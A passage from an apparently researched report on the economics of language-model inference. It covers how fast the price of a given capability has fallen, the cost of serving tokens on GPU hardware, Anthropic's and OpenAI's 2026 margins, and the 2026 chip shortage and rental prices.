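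Gundlach and colleagues divided GPQA Diamond scores into bands and found that prices fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest band and 1.7 in the lowest. Models reached the highest scores most recently, so this fits Roodman and Bye's finding that prices fall fastest soon after a capability is first reached. The cost of achieving a record score rose over the same period, but the record also rose, so that cost doesn't track the price of a fixed capability.

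### Why the estimates are so far apart

Older estimates used prices per token. *Welcome to LLMflation* (Appenzeller, 2024), an analysis from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, compared the prices of models with the same score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects. GPT-3, which scored 42, cost $60 per million tokens in November 2021. Three years later Llama 3.2 3B, a small open-weight model, reached the same score for $0.06 per million tokens, a thousandfold fall, or tenfold a year. The price of a score of 83, which only GPT-4 could reach in March 2023, fell 62-fold in 20 months, or about 12-fold a year.

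At the low end, *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that quality-adjusted prices per token fell by about 40% a year, or by a factor of about 1.7.

| Study | Period | What it prices | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appenzeller | Nov 2021 – Nov 2024 | Tokens, cheapest model at a set score | 10 times |
| Adamczewski | Nov 2021 – Feb 2025 | Tokens, cheapest model at a set score | 9 to 900 times |
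| Gundlach and colleagues | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | A whole test, best-value models | 5 to 12 times |
| Roodman | 2023 – 2026 | A test question, cheapest model and settings | 13 times |
| Zhu | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | Tokens, all models, adjusted for quality | 1.7 times |

The fastest rate, 900 times a year, is based on only four models and less than a year of prices. In Epoch AI's published table, it is the rate for matching GPT-4o's score of 53% on GPQA Diamond. The lowest price at that level fell from $7.50 in May 2024 to $0.12 in December, a 62-fold drop in seven months. The slowest rate, 9 times a year, is based on 19 months of prices for matching GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. Adamczewski noted that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

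Gundlach and colleagues found a slower fall in prices than Adamczewski did, partly because they measured the cost of running a whole test. Reasoning models, which became common during the period they studied, write far more tokens than older models, which offsets part of the fall in price per token. Their data also start later than Adamczewski's and so leave out the early years of the market, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also had nearly ten times as many models per test as Adamczewski.

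Zhu's index answers a different question. It takes every priced model with a measured capability, not just the cheapest, and estimates what a model of given capability typically lists for in each month. Zhu combined 4,605 scores on 64 tests into one capability scale, then fitted

ln(price) = *α* + *β* × capability + month effect

The month effects measure how price changes at a fixed level of capability. The 95% interval for the yearly fall in price is wide, from 10% to 59%.

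The price of the same model at the same provider fell by only about 7% a year, so a customer who stays with one model gets almost none of the savings reported in the other studies. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly, so all of the quality-adjusted fall came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices. Half of that fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Zhu found no clear change from January to July 2026.

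The gap remains when only the cheapest models are counted. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed capability. It fell 37% a year at the median level of January 2025 and 57% a year at the level that only the top quarter of models had reached. A 57% fall is a 2.3-fold decrease each year, whereas Roodman's figure for the cost of a question is a 13-fold decrease. If both rates held for the same tests and period, the number of tokens needed for a given score would have to fall five- to sixfold each year.

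A fall that large is possible, because a newer model may need very little reasoning to reach an old score that has become easy. Zhu tried to measure the cost per task directly but couldn't tell whether it rose or fell. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so they couldn't show a change over a model's life. The data also included only 14 of the 87 models that were the cheapest option somewhere in Roodman's data. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, but nobody has yet shown how much of the gap comes from models using fewer tokens.

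### Hardware, algorithms and competition

Prices can fall because chips get better, because models need less computation for the same result, or because sellers accept a smaller margin. Gundlach and colleagues separated these causes using open-weight models, assuming that competition between hosts pushes prices down to roughly the cost of computing. Any fall in open-weight prices should then come from better hardware or better algorithms. They divided that fall by the improvement in hardware to get the part due to algorithms, and divided the fall for all models by the fall for open-weight models to get the part due to competition.

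| Yearly factor, best-value models | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Open-weight models | 4.6 | 4.7 |
| Hardware | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Algorithms (open-weight ÷ hardware) | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Competition (all ÷ open-weight) | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The last three factors multiply to give the fall in the top row. Algorithms contribute the most on both tests, a factor of about 3 a year.

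The hardware factor seems to contain a small mistake. Gundlach and colleagues write that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, which implies a factor of 1.43 (1 ÷ 0.7). But the Epoch AI analysis they cite is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which implies a factor of 1.3, or a 23% fall in cost. Using 1.3 raises the contribution of algorithms to about 3.5 on GPQA Diamond and 3.6 on AIME, which slightly strengthens their conclusion.

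The choice of models affects the estimate much more. When the researchers included all open-weight models, not just the best-value ones, the yearly fall on GPQA Diamond shrank from 4.6 times to 1.2, with an interval of 0.6 to 2.4. Dividing 1.2 by either hardware factor leaves slightly less than 1, which would imply no algorithmic progress. On AIME the fall was 2.7 times, which leaves a factor of about 2 for algorithms.

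Gundlach and colleagues explain that developers also design models for other goals, such as speed or skills that a particular test doesn't cover. This is a fair reason to prefer the best-value sample, since a model built for speed is weak evidence of the cheapest way to answer science questions. But the figure of 3 describes only the most efficient models, and its interval on GPQA Diamond runs from 1.5 to 6.8.

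They cite as support a separate study of energy efficiency, which reported a 3.1-fold gain between 2023 and 2025 after allowing for better hardware. That is only about 1.8-fold a year, however. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post from February 2026, compares the figure of 3 with two others. Epoch AI had estimated that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halves every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had guessed a figure of about 4. The numbers are close, but Epoch AI's estimate is for training models rather than running them, so it doesn't independently confirm the figure of 3.

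"Algorithms" here means everything that the hardware factor and competition don't explain. Appenzeller's list of causes shows how much that can include:

- Chips can store a model's parameters with 4 bits each instead of 16, which leaves less data to move and makes the arithmetic simpler.
- Better software reduces the computation and memory traffic for each token.
- Small models trained on more text can match much larger ones. By late 2024, a model with 1 billion parameters could outperform one with 175 billion from three years earlier.
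- Further training after the main run makes a model better at following instructions.

Using fewer bits works best on chips designed for it, so part of that gain comes from hardware. Many current models also use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, open-weight models of this type offered the best value at higher scores on GPQA Diamond.

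The competition factor is the least certain. It is close to 1 on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 on AIME, and on both tests the intervals for all models and for open-weight models overlap. Faster efficiency gains by the developers of closed models could also explain part of the difference. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, an earlier post that used the same approach, provides some more direct evidence of competition. Open-weight prices fell more slowly and more evenly across levels of quality, while the lowest price across all models dropped suddenly around May 2024, perhaps because cheap open-weight models had forced the sellers of closed models to charge less.

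In Roodman and Bye's figures, two years after a model first reaches a score, the price of reaching that score is falling by a factor of 4.7 a year, almost exactly the rate for best-value open-weight models. One would expect this match if any early premium had gone by then and only technical progress were still lowering the price. But it may be a coincidence, since the two studies use different periods and mostly different tests.

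### Whether equal scores mean equal usefulness

All of these estimates treat two models with the same score as equally good. But the price of "GPT-4 level" performance at the end of May 2024 depended on the test. Epoch AI's table gives the cheapest model that matched GPT-4's original score on each of four tests.

| Test | GPT-4's score | Cheapest match | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
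| GPQA Diamond | 33% | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| Chatbot Arena (users' preferences) | 1186 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 67% | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| MMLU | 86% | Gemini 1.5 Pro | $2.19 |

Matching GPT-4's score on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, cost 17 times as much as matching its score on GPQA Diamond. GPT-4's 33% on GPQA Diamond was easy to match, since guessing among the four options for each question earns about 25%. On HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4's recorded score as early as June 2023 at less than a tenth of the price, though few users would have found it better at programming.

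Scores can also rise because a model's training data included the test questions or very similar ones. Appenzeller acknowledged that developers could have trained models on MMLU, whether deliberately or not. If a cheap new model was trained on such questions and the older model it replaces was not, the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of the ability the test is meant to measure.

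Zhu looked for signs of this in the ten tests that link older and newer models on the capability scale. A model trained on a test's questions should score higher on it than its other results predict. Six of the nine tests that Zhu could check this way behaved differently for models released in different years. Exposure to the questions would explain this, but other changes in how developers train models might too.

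Removing the six tests left the ranking of models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998, but lowered the estimated rate at which prices fell. Zhu calculated this rate in three ways, each handling errors in the capability scale differently.

| Treatment of measurement error | Yearly fall, all tests | Yearly fall, six tests removed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu's planned method | 40% | 29% |
| Corrected for error | 53% | 30% |
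| Error ignored | 59% | 32% |

The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, so the measured price fall can shrink even when the ranking stays the same. Without the six tests, a given gain in capability went with a smaller difference in price, so improvements in the models on sale counted as a smaller price cut. With Zhu's planned method, the change in the price fall is small enough to be due to chance.

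Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, causes a related problem. The small model learns to imitate the larger one on the kinds of task in the training data, which saves money for customers whose work resembles those tasks. But the small model has less room to store facts and may do worse on anything unusual.

Phi 4, the last model in the GPT-4 example, is a small model that Microsoft trained partly on text generated by larger models. It scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, the same as GPT-4o, at less than a sixtieth of the price. Replacing Phi 4 with the next cheapest models in Epoch AI's table, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, lowers the rate from 900 times a year to about 150.

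Cheap models can still do poorly on simple questions. In a test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6 Luna got a quarter of them wrong even at its highest reasoning effort, far more than the frontier models did.

Even so, results on longer tasks suggest that prices have also fallen for work beyond exam questions. In Snorkel's runs of Agents' Last Exam, GPT-6 Luna, which was on sale by October 2026, passed nearly as many tasks as Claude Fable 5, released in June, at about 1/200 of the cost. Claude Opus 4.8 is a better baseline because it passed slightly more tasks than Fable 5 for slightly less money, and Luna cost about 1/190 as much as Opus 4.8.

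## What it costs to serve a model, and how far prices exceed it

How much further prices can fall depends partly on how far they exceed serving cost, which is what a seller spends on hardware and power to run a model for its customers. Anyone can estimate this cost for an open-weight model from its size and the price of renting chips. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the sizes of their models secret, so outsiders have to rely on the companies' financial accounts. In early 2026, OpenAI took in about $1.60 for every dollar it spent on serving. Anthropic's figures are harder to interpret because they combine the costs of serving and training.

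### What sets the cost of a token

Writing a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, on top of the time to fetch the parameters from memory, which sellers share among a batch of requests that they process together. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives a formula for the chip time per token when conversations are short. It is the larger of two quantities:

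fetching = bytes per parameter × parameters ÷ (batch size × memory bandwidth)

arithmetic = 2 × parameters ÷ operations per second

An Nvidia H100 has a memory bandwidth of about 3.35 trillion bytes per second, which is how fast it can read its own memory, and does up to 989 trillion operations per second. With two bytes per parameter, reading the parameters takes as long as the arithmetic at a batch of about 295 requests. In smaller batches, the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory, and halving the batch doubles the cost per token. Larger batches slow every reply without making tokens cheaper.

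mlechner, in *The Economics of LLM Inference*, compares the chip to a painter who works on eight apartments in rotation while the coats dry. The painter finishes all eight in about 14 hours instead of 24, but each tenant waits three or four times as long.

Larger batches save less than the formula suggests, because some of the work grows with the number of requests. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) cites an experiment in which going from 8 simultaneous requests to 48 cut the cost by a factor of 2.6, compared with the factor of 6 the formula would give.

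A mixture-of-experts model is divided into parts called experts, and different tokens use different experts. The arithmetic depends only on the parameters each token uses, while the fetching depends on how many parameters the whole batch needs. If each token uses one expert in 32, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of 10 uses about 27% of the experts and a batch of 100 uses 96%. A seller with little traffic therefore fetches a large part of the model for only a few customers, so these models are cheapest to run for sellers with many customers.

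Long conversations cost more to serve because the chip has to read each customer's stored keys and values for every new token. These also take up memory, which limits the batch size. DeepSeek-V3 compresses the keys and values, which reduces both the data read and the memory used, but comparing a new token with earlier ones then takes about four times as much arithmetic.

### An estimate for an open-weight model

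Suppose a company runs Llama 3 70B, which is the same size as the Llama model in the section on caching, on four H100s at Erdil's rent of $2 per chip per hour. The parameters take up 140 of the chips' 320 gigabytes of memory, and each token of history takes up about 330 kilobytes. If the company fills the remaining memory with customers' histories, the batch size and the cost of output depend on how long those histories are:

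| Tokens of history per customer | Largest batch | Cost per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 545 | $0.10 |
| 10,000 | 54 | $0.97 |
| 100,000 | 5 | $10.10 |

Each customer receives about 42 tokens per second in all three cases, because the chips read nearly their whole memory for every step. The table's costs are for chips that read memory at full speed and lose no time communicating with each other, so real costs would be higher.

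Reading a prompt is mostly arithmetic. At 40% of the chips' top speed, a 10,000-token prompt takes about one second and costs $0.0022, or $0.22 per million tokens. After a prompt of that length, an output token costs about four and a half times as much as an input token, close to the fivefold ratio on most price lists. With 100,000 tokens of history, it costs about 26 times as much. A single price ratio therefore can't match the cost of both short and long requests.

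A request with 10,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens would cost about $0.0026, or $0.0040 if each chip rented for $3 an hour. *Inference economics*, a guide from the hosting company Inference.net, estimates that a well-optimized system with four H100s could handle one to two such requests per second on a model of the same size. At $3 an hour per chip, each request would cost $0.0017 to $0.0033. The guide may assume parameters stored with fewer than 16 bits, which would make both reading input and writing output cheaper.

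These figures assume that the chips are always in use. The rent at $3 an hour is about $8,600 a month, whether or not customers send requests. At 1.5 requests per second, the system could handle 3.9 million requests a month for about a fifth of a cent each. If customers sent only 100,000, each would cost 8.6 cents. Demand varies over the day, so even a busy seller pays for some idle chips, which is one reason to offer batch discounts for work that can wait.

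### The cost of faster replies

A seller can speed up replies by making batches smaller, but each token then costs more to produce. Serving one short request at a time, the four H100s in the example would generate about 96 tokens per second, a little over twice the speed in the table, at a cost of $23 per million tokens.

Spreading the model over more chips works better, since each chip then has fewer parameters to fetch. But the chips have to combine their results several times in every layer, and these exchanges take longer as more chips take part. Beyond some number of chips, adding another makes replies slower. Erdil calculates this number and the highest speed it allows on H100s with short prompts:

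| Model | Chips for highest speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 79 | 86 |

For large models of similar design, the shortest time per token grows roughly with the square root of the number of parameters, so a model four times as large generates text at about half the speed. Google's published tests of PaLM fit this rule. The shortest times were 4 milliseconds per token for the version with 8 billion parameters, 13 for 62 billion and 32 for 540 billion.

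In Erdil's simple model, the fastest service costs about three times as much per token as the cheapest. The range is wider in practice because limited bandwidth between chips forces sellers to use smaller batches for fast replies. OpenAI charges twice the standard price for up to 2.5 times the speed on GPT-5.6 Sol. The faster service may be more or less profitable than the standard one, depending on how OpenAI batches requests.

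### What competing hosts charge

All hosts of an open-weight model sell nearly the same product. If one charges far more than its costs, another can take its customers by charging less. Hosts also don't pay for training the model. Their prices should therefore stay close to serving cost, with an allowance for idle chips, staff and an ordinary profit.

Erdil compared the simple model with 2024 prices from the host Fireworks, which charged $0.90 per million tokens for Llama 3 70B and $0.20 for Llama 3 8B. In both cases, the price appeared to be less than twice the cost of renting the chips. The estimate above similarly puts the price at about 1.8 times the cost. At $0.90 per million tokens, a customer would have paid $0.0095 for the request with 10,500 tokens, which would have cost about $0.0053 to serve if the chips were busy half the time. Fireworks also replied at about 150 tokens per second,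 more than three times the speed in the estimate, so its costs were probably higher and the gap between price and cost smaller.

Hosts' prices are still an imperfect measure of serving cost. A host may sell at a loss to attract customers, or save money by storing the parameters less precisely, which can make the model slightly worse. Many prices may also include the cost of fast replies, as a reader pointed out in a discussion of *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*. The study reduces this problem by using the cheapest host for each model.

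Nobody outside the company can make the same estimate for a closed model with any confidence. Claude Opus 5.5 is priced at $20 per million output tokens. On the assumptions above, with 10,000 tokens of history, a model with 70 billion active parameters costs about $1 per million output tokens to serve. If cost rises in proportion to active parameters, a model with a trillion would cost about $14. Anthropic's price would be about 20 times its serving cost if Opus 5.5 were the smaller size, and about 1.4 times if it were the larger.

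Closed models may also run on cheaper hardware or more efficient software than open-weight models do. Google, for instance, designs its own chips and owns data centers, so rental prices for Nvidia chips are a poor guide to its costs.

### Making the same model cheaper to serve

The cost of serving a model can fall after its release, even on the same chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped rewrite the low-level programs that run its models on the chips, which contributed to a 20% cut in the total cost of serving the model. Sol also designed and ran hundreds of experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If "15% more efficient" means 15% more tokens from the same amount of computing, each token costs about 13% less to generate (1 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 0.87).

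If the two gains were separate and both applied to the whole cost, they would lower it by about 30%. The actual reduction is probably smaller, because the second gain applies only to output and OpenAI didn't say whether the first figure already includes the second.

OpenAI presented its price cuts of the same day as passing such gains on to customers, but not all of its prices fell in line with the reported saving. The price of GPT-5.6 Terra fell by 20%, about as much as the saving. Luna's fell by 80%, which would require a fivefold gain in efficiency to keep the same profit margin. Luna may have had larger efficiency gains, or OpenAI may have accepted a smaller profit on it to win customers. Sol's standard price didn't change, so any saving there went to OpenAI or toward the cost of faster service.

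### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

Anthropic had to publish its accounts before it could sell shares to the public. It filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on November 2 and priced the shares at $83 each on November 18 (Anthropic, 2026). The amended filing listed revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, up from $11.56 billion in the second, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

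*Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, draws on the filing and compares revenue with spending on compute and infrastructure. Revenue was 2.08 times that spending in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. The table's first-quarter figures are calculated from Sacra's nine-month totals. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue ÷ compute | Operating profit or loss |
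|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 0.97 |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | −0.57 |

In the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic's revenue covered only 58% of its spending on compute. That share fell in the third quarter but was still higher than in the first quarter.

The main reason for the recent fall was the cost of computing capacity. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its compute expense, under short-term commitments. According to the filing, this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under multi-year contracts, but the passage doesn't give the difference. The ratio would have stayed at 2.08 if Anthropic had bought all its compute under multi-year contracts and they had cost 34% less than the short-term commitments. A difference of that size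 is plausible when chips are scarce.

Lower prices mattered less. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, quotes the filing's estimate that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have been 3.5% higher and the ratio about 1.78, assuming customers would have bought as much at the higher prices. But the quarter ended on September 30, so it included only one month of Fable 5.1's cheaper cache reads, about a week of Opus 5.5, and none of the November price cuts.

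The third-quarter operating loss also includes $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. Without those charges, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

### Gross margins

A gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. For an AI company, those are mainly the costs of serving its models. Anthropic's compute expense also covers training and research, so Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to compute doesn't give a gross margin. The margin over serving compute alone depends on how much of the compute went to customers:

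| Share of third-quarter compute used for customers | Margin over serving compute |
|---|---|
| 100% | 42% |
| 75% | 56% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 25% | 85% |

The top row is the lowest possible value, since Anthropic certainly used some compute for training. But a full gross margin would also subtract other direct costs, such as customer support and the share cloud companies keep when they sell Claude, so it could be below 42%. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's projections for investors put its gross margin at roughly 50%, rising toward 77% by 2028. The same projections put 2028 revenue at $70 billion, but Sacra estimates that Anthropic was already earning at a rate of $80 billion a year by the end of October 2026, so the margin forecast may be out of date too.

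OpenAI reports the cost of serving its models separately from research. In the first quarter of 2026, it had revenue of $5.7 billion and a cost of revenue, mainly for running its models, of $3.5 billion, according to shareholder documents summarized in *烧钱与营收同步三倍增长，OpenAI Q1财务数据凸显AI盈利困局* (龙, 2026). Its gross margin was 39%, up from 33% a year earlier. *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* (张, 2026) gives 42% for 2025 as a whole, so the margin seems to have risen during 2025 and then slipped.

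These margins mean that OpenAI's customers paid more on average than it cost to serve them, which partly answers the objection in the previous section that AI companies have been selling at a loss. OpenAI still lost money overall, largely because research and development, including training, cost $8.6 billion in the quarter, almost four times its gross profit.

OpenAI's 39% gross margin means that its revenue was about 1.6 times the cost of serving, which is within Erdil's upper limit for hosts of open-weight models. But that margin covers the whole company, and about 60% of OpenAI's revenue in early 2026 came from consumer subscriptions, which may have a very different margin from the API. The figure therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's API prices are as close to cost as the hosts' prices.

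OpenAI's and Anthropic's later results are also hard to compare. 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) puts OpenAI's third-quarter revenue at $10 billion and its adjusted operating margin at −109%. Anthropic's margin was 15%. Operating margins include research and staff costs as well as the cost of serving customers, so OpenAI's can be deeply negative even if serving customers is profitable.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count revenue from cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, the cloud company keeps $20, and serving the model costs $40. Anthropic would count $100 as revenue, while OpenAI would count $80 in some of its partnerships. Both would make the same profit, but revenue would be 2.5 times serving cost in Anthropic's accounts and twice serving cost in OpenAI's.

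### Subscriptions and list prices

Company-wide margins also depend on how much subscribers use the models. A subscriber pays a fixed monthly fee, so the price per token falls as usage rises. Sacra lists Anthropic's individual plans at $20, $100 and $200 a month. The 100-turn programming job from the section on caching costs $6.52 on Claude Fable 5.2 at list prices. If a $200 plan allowed two such jobs a day, a subscriber who ran both every day would get $391 worth of tokens in a 30-day month, a discount of 49%. Four jobs a day would bring the discount to 74%.

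Such a plan can still be profitable. If serving cost were 40% of the list price, the subscriber with two jobs a day would cost Anthropic $156 a month. The one with four would cost $313, more than the fee, so the company would need lighter users to make up the difference. Usage limits cap the cost of the heaviest users, and Anthropic can tighten them without changing the price of the plan.

Subscriptions brought in 21% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and usage-based sales the other 79%. If subscribers pay less per token on average than API customers, Anthropic's margin on tokens sold at list price is higher than its overall margin. Discounts for large customers have the same effect.

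### The parts of a price

The rest of a price, after serving cost, has two possible explanations:

price = serving cost + scarcity rent + markup

Scarcity rent is the part of a price that exists because capacity can't meet demand at a lower price. If every seller's chips are fully used, a price cut would only attract requests that nobody could serve. Markup is the part that exists because buyers lack a close substitute, so a seller can charge more without losing many buyers. Either part can be negative if a company sells below cost to gain customers, but OpenAI's gross margin suggests that their sum is positive on average.

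Training is not a separate component of the price, because its cost is the same whether customers later buy a million tokens or a trillion, and spending more on it doesn't by itself let a company charge more. A seller can recover that cost only from scarcity rent and markup. For each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, OpenAI had 39 cents left after serving costs and spent $1.51 on research and development. Investors' money covered most of the difference.

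A chip shortage can also raise the cost of serving a model. When Anthropic pays extra for short-term capacity, the owner of the chips collects the scarcity rent, which Anthropic records as an ordinary expense. A shortage can therefore keep prices high even while the AI company's margin shrinks, as happened in the third quarter.

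## Limited compute as a reason for high prices

Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity because many companies wanted the same chips at once. A shortage like that could keep frontier models expensive even if no seller had any power over prices. The shortage lasted for most of 2026, and the short-term rent for one of Nvidia's main AI chips roughly quadrupled between March and November. But sellers cut token prices deeply in the same months, so the shortage can explain at most part of why frontier models are expensive.

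### From scarce chips to expensive tokens

The argument has four steps:

1. Sellers have less compute than buyers would use if tokens were cheaper.
2. A chip that is serving one customer can't serve another customer or run the seller's own research.
3. The price of each model therefore depends on how much chip time it uses, and on what the next user in line would pay for that time.
4. When more capacity arrives, the next user in line is one who values it less, so prices fall.

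As a formula, this is

price per token = chip time per token × value of chip time to the next user

Suppose a seller rents 1,000 chips for $3 an hour each. Four groups could use them:

| Use | Chips wanted | Value per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent programming | 400 | $30 |
| The seller's own research | 300 | $15 |
| Customer support | 500 | $12 |
| Sorting old documents | 1,000 | $5 |

Programming and research take 700 of the 1,000 chips. Customer support could use 500 but gets the remaining 300. If the seller charged less than $12 per chip-hour, it would attract more requests than it could serve. With 2,000 chips, it could meet the demand from all three uses and have 800 left for sorting documents, and the price would fall to $5.

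Now suppose the seller has a large model that writes 500,000 tokens per chip-hour and a small one that writes 20 million.

| Per million output tokens | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Serving cost, at $3 per chip-hour | $6.00 | $0.15 |
| Price with 1,000 chips | $24.00 | $0.60 |
| Price with 2,000 chips | $10.00 | $0.25 |

The large model costs 40 times as much because it uses 40 times as much chip time. With 1,000 chips, both models sell for four times their serving cost, and the entire difference between price and serving cost is scarcity rent rather than markup.

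If any chip can run any model, a chip shortage raises all prices by the same percentage. So when one model's price falls much further than another's, the cause must be something else, such as that model becoming more efficient or its provider accepting a lower margin.

### Chip rents in 2026

Rents for Nvidia's H100 chips rose from late 2025, although most people in the industry had expected them to fall as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026), which draws on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers of capacity, puts the price of a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 per chip-hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. Some owners renewed contracts at the rates they had charged two or three years earlier, although chips normally lose value as they age.

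Short-term rents rose faster. Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity, publishes a price index based on actual deals. The table shows its price for the B200, a Blackwell chip. The spring figures come from the investor Tunguz (2026) and the September figure from 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. The November figures come from SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The peak is calculated from the fall that followed it.

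| 2026 | B200, per chip-hour |
|---|---|
| Early March | $2.31 |
| Late April | $4.95 |
| September 7 | $6.75 |
| November 8 (peak) | about $9.95 |
| Late November | $9.07 |

Older chips became more expensive too. The H100 cost $3.28 on September 7, which was 22% more than a month before.

These prices are approximate. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares the mid-October average of $2.74 for actual deals with a median advertised price of $3.53. Most capacity is rented under contracts of six months or more, so few large buyers pay the short-term price. Still, the short-term price is a good guide to what the next user in line would pay.

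Advertised GPU rental prices rose for newer chips and fell for the oldest. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) reports that between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for the newest group of chips rose from $2.12 to $5.45. The median for chips from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60, and the median for older chips fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The mix of chips on offer changed over that time, which probably explains some of the rise in the newest group.

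The market began to ease in late November. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models through its xAI division and also rents chips to other AI companies, cut the price of small Blackwell clusters from at least $15 per chip-hour to $10–12, about what its largest customers pay. SpaceX资讯 describes the extra that small customers had been paying as a scarcity premium, which has now mostly gone. Anthropic also decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, an older chip, which SpaceX is offering for early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the market price.

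EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports a different account from Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, who said that deployments of up to about 5,000 chips were getting cheaper while tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive. Musk is selling this capacity, but his claim is plausible because large models need many chips with fast links between them. One week of data also shows prices moving in opposite directions. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 on November 28 and the B300, a stronger Blackwell chip, at $10.85.

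### Waiting lists, usage limits and contracts

Some buyers couldn't get chips at any price. In early 2026, SemiAnalysis asked hosting companies for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, and half of the companies had none available. New Blackwell systems took until June or July to arrive, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

The compute shortage reduced the service that AI companies gave their customers. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers faced outages and that the company had capped usage at peak hours. The same month, Tunguz wrote in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026) that the shortage had forced OpenAI to cancel products. By May, Anthropic had also blocked outside agent programs such as OpenClaw.

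Restricted launches are weaker evidence. OpenAI sells GPT-6 Cyber only to approved security customers, but the risk of misuse is reason enough for that.

Usage limits confirm that compute was short, but they are also evidence against the idea that scarcity set the price. A seller that charged enough to bring demand down to its capacity wouldn't need to limit usage. Anthropic evidently charged less than that, at least to subscribers, whose monthly fee doesn't rise when chips are short. The shortage also differed between companies. When Anthropic capped usage at peak hours, OpenAI announced that it would double its own limits.

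Contract terms shifted in favor of chip owners. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller AI companies began accepting terms of more than four years and paying over 20% in advance, which had been unusual. According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic rented Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center with more than 220,000 chips, for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side free to leave on 90 days' notice. That comes to at most $7.80 per chip-hour, more than three times the March price of a one-year H100 contract, though some of the chips may be newer than H100s.

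Part of the shortage comes from caution, because AI companies have to order capacity before they know how many customers they will have. Axios quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its own commitments run for years. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, or about 12 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A company in that position may prefer running short of chips to buying too many, and Amodei has signaled that he is willing to lose some customers for a while.

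### Paying to wait and paying to hurry

Demand for AI varies over the day, so a chip-hour is worth more at some times than at others. Electricity companies often charge more at peak times for the same reason. This may also explain why OpenAI's delivery options range from half price for a batch to double price for fast mode, since customers who can wait longer give OpenAI more choice about when to do the work.

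If OpenAI covers its costs on batch requests, at least half of the standard price pays for something other than off-peak serving. That could be scarce capacity at busy times or markup, and batch prices alone don't show which. A company charging a markup could still offer a discount for waiting, because it attracts customers who care most about price without lowering the price for everyone else.

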